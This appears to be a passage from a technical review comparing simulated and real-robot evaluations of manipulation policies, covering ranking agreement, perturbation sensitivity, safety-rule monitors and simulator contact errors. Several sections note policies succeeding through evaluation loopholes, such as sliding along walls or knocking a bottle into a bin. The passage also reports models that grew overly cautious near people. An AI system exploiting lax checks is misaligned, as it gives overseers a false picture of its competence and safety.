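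They cite an earlier measurement that shows why such a test needs hardware. An arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds when its controller did not account for the liquid, but the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5 degrees. A simulator that treats the container as a solid block would rate the faster stop as better.

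The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally, and it shares two limits with the searches described earlier. It would miss any hazard that the simulator cannot produce, so the site would also need tests based on other sources, such as accident reports or ordinary use. Estimating a violation rate for homes from the share of violations at the site would require data on how often the chosen conditions arise in homes.

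Testers who work from safety standards need the same missing figures. According to Tsai and colleagues' summary, ISO 13482, the international standard for personal-care robots, covers hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property. It applies to reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use. To support a claim that broad with trials, a tester has to decide which uses are foreseeable in a home and how many of the trials each should get.

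## Whether simulated failure rates and weak points match real ones

SureSim's correction needs paired trials of the policy under test. A developer without them must use other people's paired trials to decide how far to trust a simulator. Those trials support different conclusions about how policies rank, which conditions make them fail, and how often they fail.

### Three simulators against one arm

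In June 2026, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM with the same real robot, a DROID arm. It tested five VLAs (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7) on nine tabletop tasks, including picking and placing, rotating objects, and opening and closing things. Each simulated task had a real counterpart with the same required skill and success criterion.

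The researchers altered the image (blur, contrast and lighting), the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled, one at a time. They ran 20 simulated rollouts and 5 real ones for each combination of policy, task and perturbation, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each simulator's ordering of the five policies and the ordering from real rollouts.

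| Simulator | Altered images | Changed layouts | Reworded instructions | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.400 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 |

REALM did best on average, but it beat VLA-Arena only because of the altered images. Over the other three kinds of change, VLA-Arena averages 0.77 and REALM 0.73. With altered images, VLA-Arena ranked GR00T N1.7, the best of the five policies on the real arm, fourth and π0-FAST, the worst, second.

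SIMPLER has no test with unfamiliar objects, and the researchers left out two of its rotation tasks because they lacked training data for them. SIMPLER's low average supports Jain and colleagues' doubts about using it for recent policies. GR00T N1.6 consistently ranked higher in SIMPLER, where it came second or third, than on the real arm, where it came fourth or last. The result shows that a simulator's agreement with one real set-up may not carry over to another. It does not contradict Li and colleagues' original findings, because they had matched SIMPLER to two other robots.

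Five real rollouts per combination of policy and task is very few. The rankings pool the nine tasks, so each real success rate comes from about 45 rollouts. At a true rate of 50%, its standard error is about 7 points, and the difference between two such policies has a standard error of about 11. Two policies whose true rates differ by 10 points would appear in the wrong order about one time in six from noise in the real rollouts alone. With only five policies, a random ordering would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or better about 12% of the time. The researchers warn against treating their results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

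They also checked whether the disagreements came from mismatched objects. Results for the banana task agreed least across simulators, so they replaced REALM's banana with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber, briefly fine-tuning the policies for each. The success rates changed, but the order of the policies did not. They conclude that a simulator's overall realism affects the ranking more than the choice of object does. The test covered only one task, with objects of similar shape, but it also shows that a simulated success rate can depend on which object the tester chooses.

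### Rankings in other paired tests

Developers who test their own simulators report better agreement. Hickok's and DREAM's simulators both ranked their policies correctly. In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) tested only whether simulation could identify which of two policies a developer should deploy. They scanned three scenes, used two kinds of two-armed robot, and compared two versions of π0.5 on each of three tasks. They ran each policy 20 times on real robots and 80 times in simulation per scene. The same policy won in simulation and in the real tests in eight of nine comparisons.

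Guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time. But the nine comparisons involve three pairs of policies, each tested in three scenes, so a pair with a clear winner can contribute three correct answers. The result is good evidence that the simulator ranks those three pairs correctly, but weaker evidence that it would correctly rank a fourth.

A fault in the physics engine can also distort a ranking. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, 2026) examined cases in which a policy put an object into a container and the simulator then threw the object out. PhysX, an engine that several robot benchmarks use, sometimes calculated that an object overlapped a thin container wall by about two centimetres when the two were not touching. It corrected this false overlap within one time step by pushing the object away at several metres per second, and the benchmark recorded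 a failed rollout.

The cause was a fixed threshold in the collision calculation, which treated small pieces of thin wall as having no area. Across five models, the rank agreement between simulation and a real robot was 0.40 with the engine as released and 0.97 after the repair. With so few models, neither number is precise. Still, a developer comparing policies that put things into baskets could have chosen the wrong one because of this simulator error.

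The evidence that simulators rank policies correctly is therefore fairly good when the simulator closely matches the test set-up and the policies differ clearly. It is weaker for general benchmarks. Much of the best evidence comes from teams testing their own systems, and the independent comparison of three simulators found only moderate agreement.

### Which changes do the most harm

A developer also wants to know which weakness to fix first. The scores for harm in *A Practical Recipe*, which run from 0 for the least damaging kind of change to 1 for the most damaging, come from a formula. For environment e (a simulator or the real robot), policy m, kind of perturbation d and success rate S, the score, called the sensitivity, is

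$$I_{e,m,d}=\frac{\max_{d'}S_{e,m,d'}-S_{e,m,d}}{\max_{d'}S_{e,m,d'}-\min_{d'}S_{e,m,d'}}$$

where d′ runs over all the kinds of perturbation available in that environment. Suppose a policy succeeds 70% of the time with altered images, 65% with reworded instructions, 50% with changed layouts and 40% with unfamiliar objects. Its sensitivities are 0, 0.17, 0.67 and 1. The table gives the averages over the five VLAs.

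| Environment | Altered images | Reworded instructions | Changed layouts | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.008 | 0.241 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.670 | – |

On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most harm to all five policies, and altered images were among the least harmful changes. Only REALM ranked the kinds of perturbation in the same order as the real tests, though it overstated the effect of reworded instructions. In VLA-Arena, changed layouts did the most harm to every policy. SIMPLER's scores cover three kinds of perturbation, so the real scores for those three would differ from the ones in the table. Even so, altered images did more harm than reworded instructions in SIMPLER, the reverse of the real result.

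The sensitivities don't reflect the size of the harm. A policy that succeeds 70%, 69%, 66% and 64% of the time under the four kinds of change has the same sensitivities as the policy in the example, although its worst loss is 6 points instead of 30. When a policy's success rates are this close together, a few lucky rollouts can reverse its profile. The formula also compares each perturbation with the least damaging one, not with ordinary conditions, so a sensitivity near zero for altered images doesn't mean they do no harm.

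Part of the difference between simulators comes from the perturbations. The researchers could not make the unfamiliar objects identical across simulators, so they used each simulator's own set. VLA-Arena's low score of 0.297 could mean that its unfamiliar objects were easier to handle. The researchers also replaced REALM's layout test, which they say kept the object to pick up in place while other things changed, with a version that moved that object. REALM's good match with the real robot is therefore partly due to their modifications.

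The researchers report that simulators that rank policies better also reproduce weak points better, and they suggest that designers match the severity of simulated perturbations to real ones. The suggestion is sensible, but the pattern comes from only three simulators. Two unrelated scores would rank three simulators in the same order one time in six.

### How the categories affect the answer

Which changes hurt a policy most depends on how a tester groups them. Jin et al. (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, varied conditions separately on real robots and found that distracting objects on the table lowered success most, followed by replacing the object to be handled, then lighting changes. Lighting also had a small effect on the DROID arm, but the main weak point there was different. A developer who had tested only the four categories in *A Practical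 Recipe* might have missed clutter.

"Visual changes" is also too broad a category. In RoboLab, Yang and colleagues found that policies succeeded 90 to 100% of the time under different shadows and colour temperatures and under 500-fold changes in brightness, but much less often when the wrist camera moved. The three-simulator comparison changed blur, contrast and light in its images, so the low sensitivity it found doesn't show how policies would respond to a camera knocked out of position. The RoboLab results come from simulation, but they show why lighting and camera position should be tested separately on a real robot too.

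Hickok compared weak points more broadly. He trained one GR00T N1.6 policy only on real demonstrations and tested it on the real arm, and trained another only on simulated demonstrations and tested it in the simulator. Each policy made 906 attempts, matched by task, instruction and objects, though the objects' exact positions differed. Across 15 conditions, which combined five task types with three levels of object familiarity, the real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.86.

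The kinds of failure also changed in the same direction on the real arm and in simulation. With objects from the training data, most failures on the spatial tasks were inaccurate placements, 69% on the real arm and 62% in simulation. With objects from entirely new classes, most involved choosing the wrong object or failing to grasp one, 74% on the real arm and 93% in simulation. Knowing which kind of failure is most common would help a developer decide whether to work on placement or on recognising and grasping new objects.

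The match was much looser for individual attempts. Both policies failed in 144 of the matched pairs, but they failed for the same kind of reason in only 47% of those 144. On the "next to" task, the two policies had the same outcome in 49% of pairs, about what would be expected by chance given their success rates. The policies were trained on different data, so the simulator was only one possible cause of these disagreements.

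Perturbations reveal little about a policy that already fails in the unaltered simulation, as with GR00T N1.5 in REALM. Such a policy may still do better on the real robot. Ranawaka and colleagues report that GR00T N1.6 never succeeded at stacking dishware or storing a marker in simulation, but succeeded in 40% and 32% of real attempts, respectively.

A simulator is most useful for finding a policy's weak points when the changes being compared have very different effects, as unfamiliar objects and mild changes in lighting do. When two changes lower the success rate by similar amounts, or when the policy nearly always fails in simulation, the developer needs real trials to decide which weakness to work on.

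### Light fine-tuning and too much of it

Some of the disagreement arises because a policy trained on real images has never seen simulated ones. *A Practical Recipe* therefore fine-tuned the five VLAs on demonstrations that people recorded in REALM by steering the robot with a headset and hand controllers. It then repeated the simulated tests and compared them with the same real results.

| Agreement with the real robot | REALM, original policies | REALM, after fine-tuning |
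|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.700 | 0.875 |
| Average Pearson correlation | 0.785 | 0.878 |
| Average MMRV | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Average error in sensitivity | 0.110 | 0.041 |

The researchers tried fine-tuning with 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations per task. Five improved several measures, and ten gave the best overall agreement with real results. With 20, the ranking was still reasonable, but the weak points matched the real ones less well than without fine-tuning, much as overlong training lowered the correlation in PolaRiS. They suspect that the policies had begun to repeat movements learned in a simple simulated environment and had become less sensitive to changes such as reworded instructions. A policy that ignores the instruction can look robust to new wordings as long as the task stays the same.

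Some of the π policies did worse at stacking cubes after fine-tuning. The researchers see this as acceptable because the aim is to make the test more accurate, not to raise the score.

However, the best amount of fine-tuning was known only after comparison with the real robot. The gain would probably be somewhat smaller for a new set of policies, because ten demonstrations were chosen for giving the best match on the same real rollouts used to report it. A team without real trials would not know whether ten demonstrations were too few or too many for its own simulator.

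Fine-tuning, as in PolaRiS, can also remove the weakness that a stress test is meant to find. A developer can reduce this risk by running the policy in simulation before and after fine-tuning, then checking on the real arm any weak point that disappears.

### Simulated success that was too high

The evidence that simulation matches reality is weakest for failure rates. Hickok's test on 45 matched layouts included five systems, four of which were learned policies fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was an agent in which GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI language model, wrote code to control the arm and used one of those policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

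| System | Simulated success | Real success | Real failures per simulated failure | Pairs with the same outcome | Same outcome expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 2.3 | 76% | 60% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 1.4 | 64% | 51% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 1.7 | 56% | 47% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 1.6 | 64% | 51% |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% | 1.1 | 91% | 68% |

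Every system did better in simulation. Simulated and real outcomes agreed 91% of the time for MolmoAct2-SO101, but it usually failed in both settings, so the outcomes would often agree even if the simulator did not reveal which layouts are hard. The last column shows how often the outcomes would match if the simulated and real results were unrelated. Agreement for GR00T N1.7 was only about 8 points above that figure.

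Galaxea 0.5 accounts for 11 of the 57 successes that occurred only in simulation and 5 of the 10 that occurred only on the real arm. A split as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur by chance about one time in five, so Galaxea 0.5's 13-point gap between simulated and real success rates is uncertain. The much larger gaps for GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Hickok attributes the low real-world scores on the two bin tasks largely to the light plastic bin, because a rollout fails if the bin moves more than half an inch. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. Even the agent knocked the bin in five of its 16 real failures.

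The bin explains only part of the gap. Across the five systems, the simulator produced 47 more successes than the real arm, and only 24 of these came from the bin tasks. On the other three tasks, the systems succeeded in 49% of simulated attempts and 32% of real ones. Hickok also reports that many of the larger objects were only 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size in simulation, which probably made some of them easier to grip. The policies had also trained in the simulator and then ran in a real room that was new to them.

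He concludes that simulated success rates should be treated as an upper bound on real ones. That is reasonable for his own results but would be unsafe as a general rule.

### Simulated success that was too low

*DREAM* tested three policies trained on 100 real demonstrations per task. Their success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation than in the real world. The exception was SmolVLA on the task of putting two pieces of fruit on a plate, where the two rates were the same but both low.

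Each real success rate came from 15 trials, so a single trial changes it by almost 7 percentage points. Any one of DREAM's gaps could be chance. The five gaps together are more persuasive because they all had the same sign, which would happen by chance one time in 16, counting both the all-positive and all-negative cases.

For two of SimFoundry's harder tasks, Ranawaka and colleagues report much larger errors in the same direction.

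| Task | Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | π0 | 100% | 34% |
| Stack dishware | π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| Stack dishware | GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Store marker | π0 | 48% | 4% |
| Store marker | π0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Store marker | GR00T N1.6 | 32% | 0% |

MMRV was zero on both tasks, and the correlations were 0.88 and 0.92. But π0 failed to stack the dishes in two out of three attempts in simulation and never failed on the real robot. A developer using the simulator to decide whether π0 was ready for that task would have rejected it.

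False contacts also inflate simulated failure rates. Zhou and colleagues tested LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video along with its actions, on five tasks that involved placing objects into containers. In 40 of its 44 failures, the false contacts they had traced had moved an object. With the smaller collision threshold and no change to the policy, LingBot-VA failed in 2 of 100 new episodes, compared with 11 before.

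### Why one correction factor is not enough

The paired tests suggest that a policy usually does better in the setting where it was trained. Hickok's policies trained in simulation and did better there, while those in DREAM and SimFoundry trained on real recordings and did better on the robot. This is plausible because the policy meets slightly unfamiliar images and movements in the other setting. But other errors can outweigh this effect. Success rates in video models can be too high even for policies trained on real data, because the video may show a missed grasp as a successful lift. LingBot-VA's score was too low even though it ran in the benchmark its developers had prepared it for.

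The error also varies within a single study. Hickok's simulator overstated success by 21 points on average. Subtracting 21 points from every simulated rate would put MolmoAct2-SO101 at about 3%, when its real rate was 16%, and GR00T N1.7 at about 35%, when its real rate was 24%. SimFoundry's simulator understated success at stacking dishware by 66 points for π0 and 36 for π0.5. Subtracting Hickok's 21 points from DREAM's simulated rates would roughly triple or quadruple an error of 7 to 10 points.

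Nishizawa and colleagues chose correctly between policies eight times out of nine, but their simulated success rates had an average absolute error of about 31 points. Their simulator attaches an object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it, so the object cannot slip out. They accept this approximation because they want to choose between policies and do not claim to predict success rates. A tester estimating a failure rate, however, needs to count the slips that this simulator leaves out.

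A measured correction to a simulated failure rate is reliable only for the policy, task and conditions that produced it. A correction from well-lit rollouts may be wrong in dim light, so a stress test needs real trials in each condition.

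## Whether simulated damage rates match real ones

A simulator that predicts success well may still predict spills, collisions and breakage badly. To compare damage rates, testers need a program that detects harm in the simulated scene and a way to detect the same harm on a real table.

### Rules that a program can check

Peng and colleagues attached a safety rule to each of 200 simulated household tasks. The tasks include taking a cup from a crowded table, opening a drawer with something standing in its path, and closing a jar before carrying it. The rules use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. The jar rule is

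$$\varphi=\big(\text{on}(jar,table)\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{closed}(jar)\big)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\big(\neg\text{dropped}(jar)\wedge\text{upright}(jar)\big)$$

**G** means "at every step". **W**, or "weak until", requires the jar to stay on the table until its lid is closed, or throughout if the lid never closes. The second half forbids dropping or tipping the jar at any time. The simulator stores the position and angle of every object, so a program can check each term directly. For example, "upright" is true when the jar tilts by no more than 30 degrees.

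Before the rollout, software turns the formula into a small state machine. For the first half of the formula, the machine starts in a waiting state and stays there while the open jar stands on the table. Closing the lid moves it to a fulfilled state. Lifting the open jar moves it permanently to a violated state. If the arm lifts the open jar, puts it back, closes the lid and carries the jar to its destination, the rollout counts as both a success and a violation, because the monitor keeps watching after a violation and never stops the robot.

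A monitor detects only what its rule covers. Closing the lid once satisfies the first half of the jar rule, so if the lid later springs open in mid-air, the monitor records no violation as long as the jar stays upright. In tasks with liquid, a spill counts only if the container loses more than 15% of its contents. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a rollout without violations is not necessarily safe in general.

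### Damage as a number

Balaji and colleagues compute how much damage an object suffers instead of checking rules. Each part of an object, and of the robot, starts with a health of 100. At every step, their software splits the contact forces on a part into F∥, along the direction in which the part is accelerating, and F⊥, at right angles to it. A knock mostly produces F∥, and a squeeze mostly F⊥. The loss of health is

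$$d=\Lambda\,\max\big(\alpha F_{\parallel}+\beta F_{\perp}-E,\;0\big)$$

Here E is the load the part can bear, Λ sets how fast health falls beyond that load, and α and β set how sensitive the part is to knocks and squeezes. An object's health is the lowest health among its parts.

For example, a hypothetical glass might have α = β = 1, E = 20 newtons and Λ = 0.5. A gripper squeezing it with 30 newtons would remove 5 points at each step and destroy it in 20 steps. If E were 35 newtons, the same grip would do no damage. Users have to enter these values by hand for each object, so the simulated damage rate depends partly on their judgement of how fragile the object is.

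Heat damage grows with how many degrees an object's temperature is outside its safe range, and fluid damage grows with the number of liquid particles touching a part. The software computes both in only one of its two simulators, because the other doesn't track temperature or liquids.

NVIDIA's GR00T, without training on these tasks, opened a microwave door in 92% of simulated rollouts but did so without damage in only 4%. The share of successes that caused damage was far higher than the 6 to 21% that Peng and colleagues found, but the tasks, policies and detectors all differ, so the comparison is little evidence of which policies are more dangerous.

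An average can obscure large differences between tasks within one benchmark. The crowded-table tasks produced most of the successes used to calculate the 6 to 21% range, but no violations. In the other five groups of tasks, the share of successes with a violation was 20% for π0.5, 52% for π0, 76% for GR00T N1.6 and 92% for SmolVLA, although SmolVLA succeeded only 13 times in those groups.

### Policies that look safe because they do nothing

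A policy can avoid breaking rules by never touching anything relevant to its task. Peng and colleagues ran more than 23,000 simulated rollouts, including some with three policies that had not been trained on their tasks. These three completed fewer than 2% of the tasks in ordinary conditions but broke no rule in 78 to 83% of rollouts. In half to four-fifths of those violation-free rollouts, the arm never touched a relevant object.

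The researchers therefore call a rollout "engaged" once the arm touches a relevant object, and count only violations after that contact. The overall violation rate is the share of engaged rollouts multiplied by the violation rate among those rollouts.

| Policy | Engaged rollouts | Violations among engaged rollouts | Violations among all rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, before fine-tuning | 41% | 54% | 22.3% |
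| π0.5, after | 84% | 21% | 17.5% |
| π0, before | 56% | 30% | 16.7% |
| π0, after | 96% | 25% | 23.8% |
| SmolVLA, before | 33% | 51% | 16.8% |
| SmolVLA, after | 89% | 42% | 37.3% |

All three policies handled objects more safely after fine-tuning, but π0 and SmolVLA broke rules more often overall because they touched things much more often. Someone deciding whether to use π0 in a kitchen needs the overall rate of violations, while a developer trying to improve its handling needs the rate among engaged rollouts.

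A policy can also look cautious when it fails to carry out a dangerous instruction only because it is clumsy. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs simulated scenes that require nearly the same movement, one harmless and one harmful, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a hob. If a policy completes the harmless task, clumsiness is a less likely reason for not completing the harmful one.

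Their software also records when the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, when it reaches a position from which harm is imminent, and when the harm is complete. On a task that involved inserting an object into an electrical outlet, the VLA NORA completed the harmful action in 34% of rollouts and the VLA-Adapter model in 36%. NORA would look slightly safer if a tester counted only completed harm, but it reached the point just before harm in 62% of rollouts, compared with 46% for VLA-Adapter.

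### Twelve matched comparisons

Peng and colleagues compared their simulator with a real Franka arm on one crowded-table task and a drawer task shortened to end once the drawer was open and its path clear. They ran each of their three strongest policies 30 times per scene under ordinary conditions. They then ran each policy another 30 times per scene, changing the target object's colour in half of these rollouts and moving the objects in the other half. The twelve combinations of policy, scene and condition total 360 simulated and 360 real rollouts. The table gives counts out of 30.

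| Scene | Policy | Successes, simulated | Successes, real | Violations, simulated | Violations, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded table, ordinary | π0.5 | 24 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| | π0 | 23 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Crowded table, altered | π0.5 | 18 | 27 | 0 | 17 |
| | π0 | 15 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Drawer, ordinary | π0.5 | 13 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
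| | π0 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 21 |
| Drawer, altered | π0.5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| | π0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| All | | 131 | 134 | 46 | 123 |

Simulated and real rates of safe success (finishing the task without a violation) had a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.91 for success and 0.09 for violations. In total, the simulator recorded almost exactly the real number of successes but little more than a third of the real violations.

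Most of the gap between the simulated and real violation counts comes from the altered scenes. In ordinary conditions, the simulator recorded 27 violations in 180 rollouts and the real arm 33. In the altered scenes, the simulator recorded 19 and the real arm 90. A stress test in this simulator would have suggested that altering the scene made the policies slightly less dangerous, but on the real arm it nearly tripled the number of violations.

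On the crowded table, the simulator recorded no violations in 180 rollouts, which would normally imply a rate below about 1.7%, but the real rate was 32%. More simulated rollouts would not have helped, since the wider benchmark also recorded no violations in about 4,000 crowded-table rollouts in which the arm touched a relevant object.

Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation "predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is". The first half of this claim relies on the safe success rate, which ranked the three policies in the same order in simulation and on the real arm in all four settings. But a policy can have a low safe success rate because it fails at the task. In simulation, 127 of the 131 successes were free of violations, so the safe success rate was almost the same as the success rate.

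Simulated violation rates did not match real ones in the altered drawer scene. π0.5 had the fewest violations in simulation and GR00T N1.6 the most, but the order was reversed on the real arm. Some unsafe behaviour did carry over. GR00T N1.6 sometimes knocked over the object in front of the drawer before opening it, both in simulation and on the real arm. A violation seen in simulation is therefore worth trying to reproduce on hardware, even if its simulated frequency is unreliable.

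### How firm the mismatch is

The correlation across the twelve combinations is 0.09, with a rough 95% interval of −0.51 to 0.63. The true relationship could be moderately positive, though it is probably weaker than the one for success, whose interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.98. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the twelve combinations share three policies and two scenes. The difference between 0 and 57 violations on the crowded table is still far too large to be chance.

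The scoring methods also differed, with a program judging the simulated rollouts and the robot's operator judging the real ones by eye. The operator may have counted wobbles that the program would have ignored, since on a crowded table without liquids the program counts an object as tipped only if it tilts more than 45 degrees. But strict scoring alone does not easily explain why the operator recorded only 4 violations in 90 trials on the ordinary crowded table and 53 in 90 on the altered one.

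The simulated and real scenes also matched only approximately. Each task had one physical set-up, so a cup standing a few centimetres closer to the arm's path could have caused repeated violations. It is unclear from the published counts whether recolouring or moving objects caused most of the harm, because the counts combine both kinds of trial. In at least some tasks, the simulator also gives the gripper some help with grasping, which could make drops rarer than on a real arm.

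To help separate these explanations, testers could track the real objects with markers and apply the same program to both settings, and the operator could score videos of the simulated rollouts. If the rates still disagreed, the cause would lie in the scenes or the physics. Without that evidence, the comparison is a good reason to distrust a low simulated violation rate, especially in altered scenes. It doesn't rule out predicting violation rates in simulation, because a closer copy of the table might have done better.

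### What other real-robot tests add

Balaji and colleagues tested whether training a policy to avoid simulated damage also reduces real damage. They trained one policy on demonstrations collected without damage feedback, and another on demonstrations after removing every episode with noticeable simulated damage. Both policies received object positions instead of camera images, so errors in simulated images could not affect the result. Each policy then made 20 attempts on a real arm, ten at putting a cereal box on a shelf and ten at pouring water.

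On the real arm, the first policy behaved unsafely in 75% of trials and the second in 15%, though they completed the task about equally often (70% and 75%). Unsafe behaviour included toppling a fragile object and spilling water on a laptop. The difference in unsafe behaviour is too large to be chance, so the simulated damage signal gave useful guidance for training. But the experiment didn't compare simulated rates with real ones, so it doesn't show whether the simulator would have predicted rates near 75% and 15%.

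The HazardArena tests allow a loose comparison of how often a policy completes harmful actions in simulation and on a real robot. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π0 only on harmless tasks, then gave it harmful instructions. The model completed the harmful action in 33% of simulated rollouts on average, and in 39.6% of trials on a real arm with safe stand-ins, such as a soft mannequin for a baby. After further training on examples of refusal, the rates fell to 4% in simulation and 0.4% on the real arm. The results are not matched, because the simulated averages cover ten pairs of tasks and the real ones cover five groups. The researchers report them as a trend that persists on hardware.

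This closer agreement is consistent with the poor match for violations. In HazardArena, the harm is the goal of the instruction, so the rate of harm is a success rate, which simulators can predict fairly well. Most violations in the other comparison were side effects, such as knocking over a neighbouring object, and depended on details of contact and position that may hardly affect success. A developer could reasonably trust a simulator more to predict whether a policy will follow an instruction to put a phone on a hob than how many glasses it will break while clearing a table.

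*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested robots controlled by general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, instead of VLAs. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. It counts actual harm as well as potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Across six models, harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%, but the two extremes probably come from different settings. The higher rate equals 10 out of 13, which matches the 13 physical tasks, and the lower one fits 25 out of 276, which matches three runs of each simulated task. The range is therefore a poor measure of how much the models differ in either setting.

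Zhu and colleagues also report a "Human-Presence Gap": some models became overly cautious when real people were near the physical robot but carried on normally in similar simulated scenes. If that caution prevents accidents as well as useful work, simulation could overestimate the harm rate for tasks near people, the opposite of the error on the crowded table.

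## Hazards that simulation leaves out

The paired tests by Peng and colleagues don't show why their simulator missed every violation on the crowded table, but other studies trace particular simulation errors to their causes. Some of those errors let a dangerous policy pass its test, while others make a competent policy perform badly in simulation, which slows development but causes no damage.

### Robots that slid along walls

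In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine learned policies that drive a wheeled robot to a given point in a room, using sensor images and the robot's position but no map. They scanned a laboratory room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. They then ran the policies from matched starting points, 405 times in simulation and 405 times on the robot. The real runs took about 40 hours.

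The first comparison used the simulator settings from a public competition held that year. Nearly every policy reached its goal almost every time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18. Much of the mismatch came from how the simulator, Habitat, handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, Habitat slid it along the wall, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Many simulators and game engines allow this sliding by default because it makes control smoother for people.

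When a simulator allows sliding, it removes only the part of a robot's movement that points into the wall, so a collision changes the robot's path only slightly. If a robot meets a wall at an angle of 30 degrees and the policy orders a 25-centimetre step forward, the robot still advances about 22 centimetres. The rollout continues, and if the robot reaches its goal, the run counts as a success despite the collision. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, which could cut through an obstacle, so some paths scored as shorter than any route a real robot could take.

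Switching off sliding raised the correlation between simulated and real success from 0.18 to 0.844, and from 0.603 to 0.875 for a score that also rewards short paths. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise and kept the one that best matched the real runs. With only nine policies, the 95% interval for 0.844 is also wide, from about 0.41 to 0.97. The gain came from the sliding rule alone, since neither the competition settings nor the best settings included movement noise.

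The researchers blame policies that learned to use sliding as a shortcut. However, sliding also raised the simulator scores of the six policies, out of nine, that had trained with it switched off. On the path-length score, which runs from 0 to 1, those six averaged 0.63 in the simulator with sliding, 0.50 without it and 0.55 on the real robot. A forgiving contact rule can therefore inflate the results of a policy that had no chance to learn to exploit it, such as a household arm's policy trained on real recordings.

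Simulations of robot arms can hide failures. A simulator that fixes an object to the gripper on contact can't show a drop, and a video model may draw a missed grasp as a successful lift. The definition of success can also be lenient. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited seven simulated benchmarks. In one task, the instruction was to pick up a bottle and drop it in a bin, but the robot could pass by knocking the bottle off the table so that it rolled into the target area. In a real kitchen, that would sometimes break the bottle. When the researchers required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle fell, the success rate of one policy, which had been altered to compute faster, dropped from 28% to 22%.

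A limit on collisions helps little if it is high. Kadian and colleagues capped collisions at 40 per run to protect the robot, so a run with 39 collisions still counts as a success if the robot reaches its goal. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) adopted the same limit.

### Tight fits and slipping grasps

Contact errors matter most when parts have to fit closely. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes digital twins of eight tabletop tasks and a VLA trained only on real demonstrations. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 on five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, but fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were added: putting a pair of glasses on a shelf with two hands, sliding a ring onto a rod, and stacking three cups.

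The simulator was too pessimistic about the glasses. The policy succeeded in 70% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. After a poor first attempt in simulation, the legs of the glasses might fold, leaving the policy with a scene unlike anything in its training data. X Square Robot attributes the gap to the simulator, the controller or the rendering, without separating them. But three features of simulated contact would all do more harm in a tight fit than in a basket:

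- **Collision shapes.** To calculate contact quickly, X2Real first tries to replace an object with a box, sphere or capsule, then with a convex hull, the shape that stretched film would make around it. It splits the object into several convex pieces only where a hollow matters for the task. A convex hull would close the hole in the ring completely. Splitting the ring reopens the hole, but an error of a millimetre at its edge can still decide whether it passes over the rod.
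- **Rigid bodies.** Real rings, finger pads and spectacle legs bend slightly, so a part that is a little out of line can still slide into place. A rigid part is more likely to jam.
- **Friction.** When a part touches an edge, friction determines whether it slides past or sticks. X2Real assigns friction from an estimate of the object's material, based on its appearance and category.

Similar success rates can also hide different behaviour. The same VLA put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. It picked up the spoon on the first try on the real robot, but needed about ten tries in nearly every simulated episode. The extra tries would create far more opportunities for accidental knocks in simulation than on the real robot.

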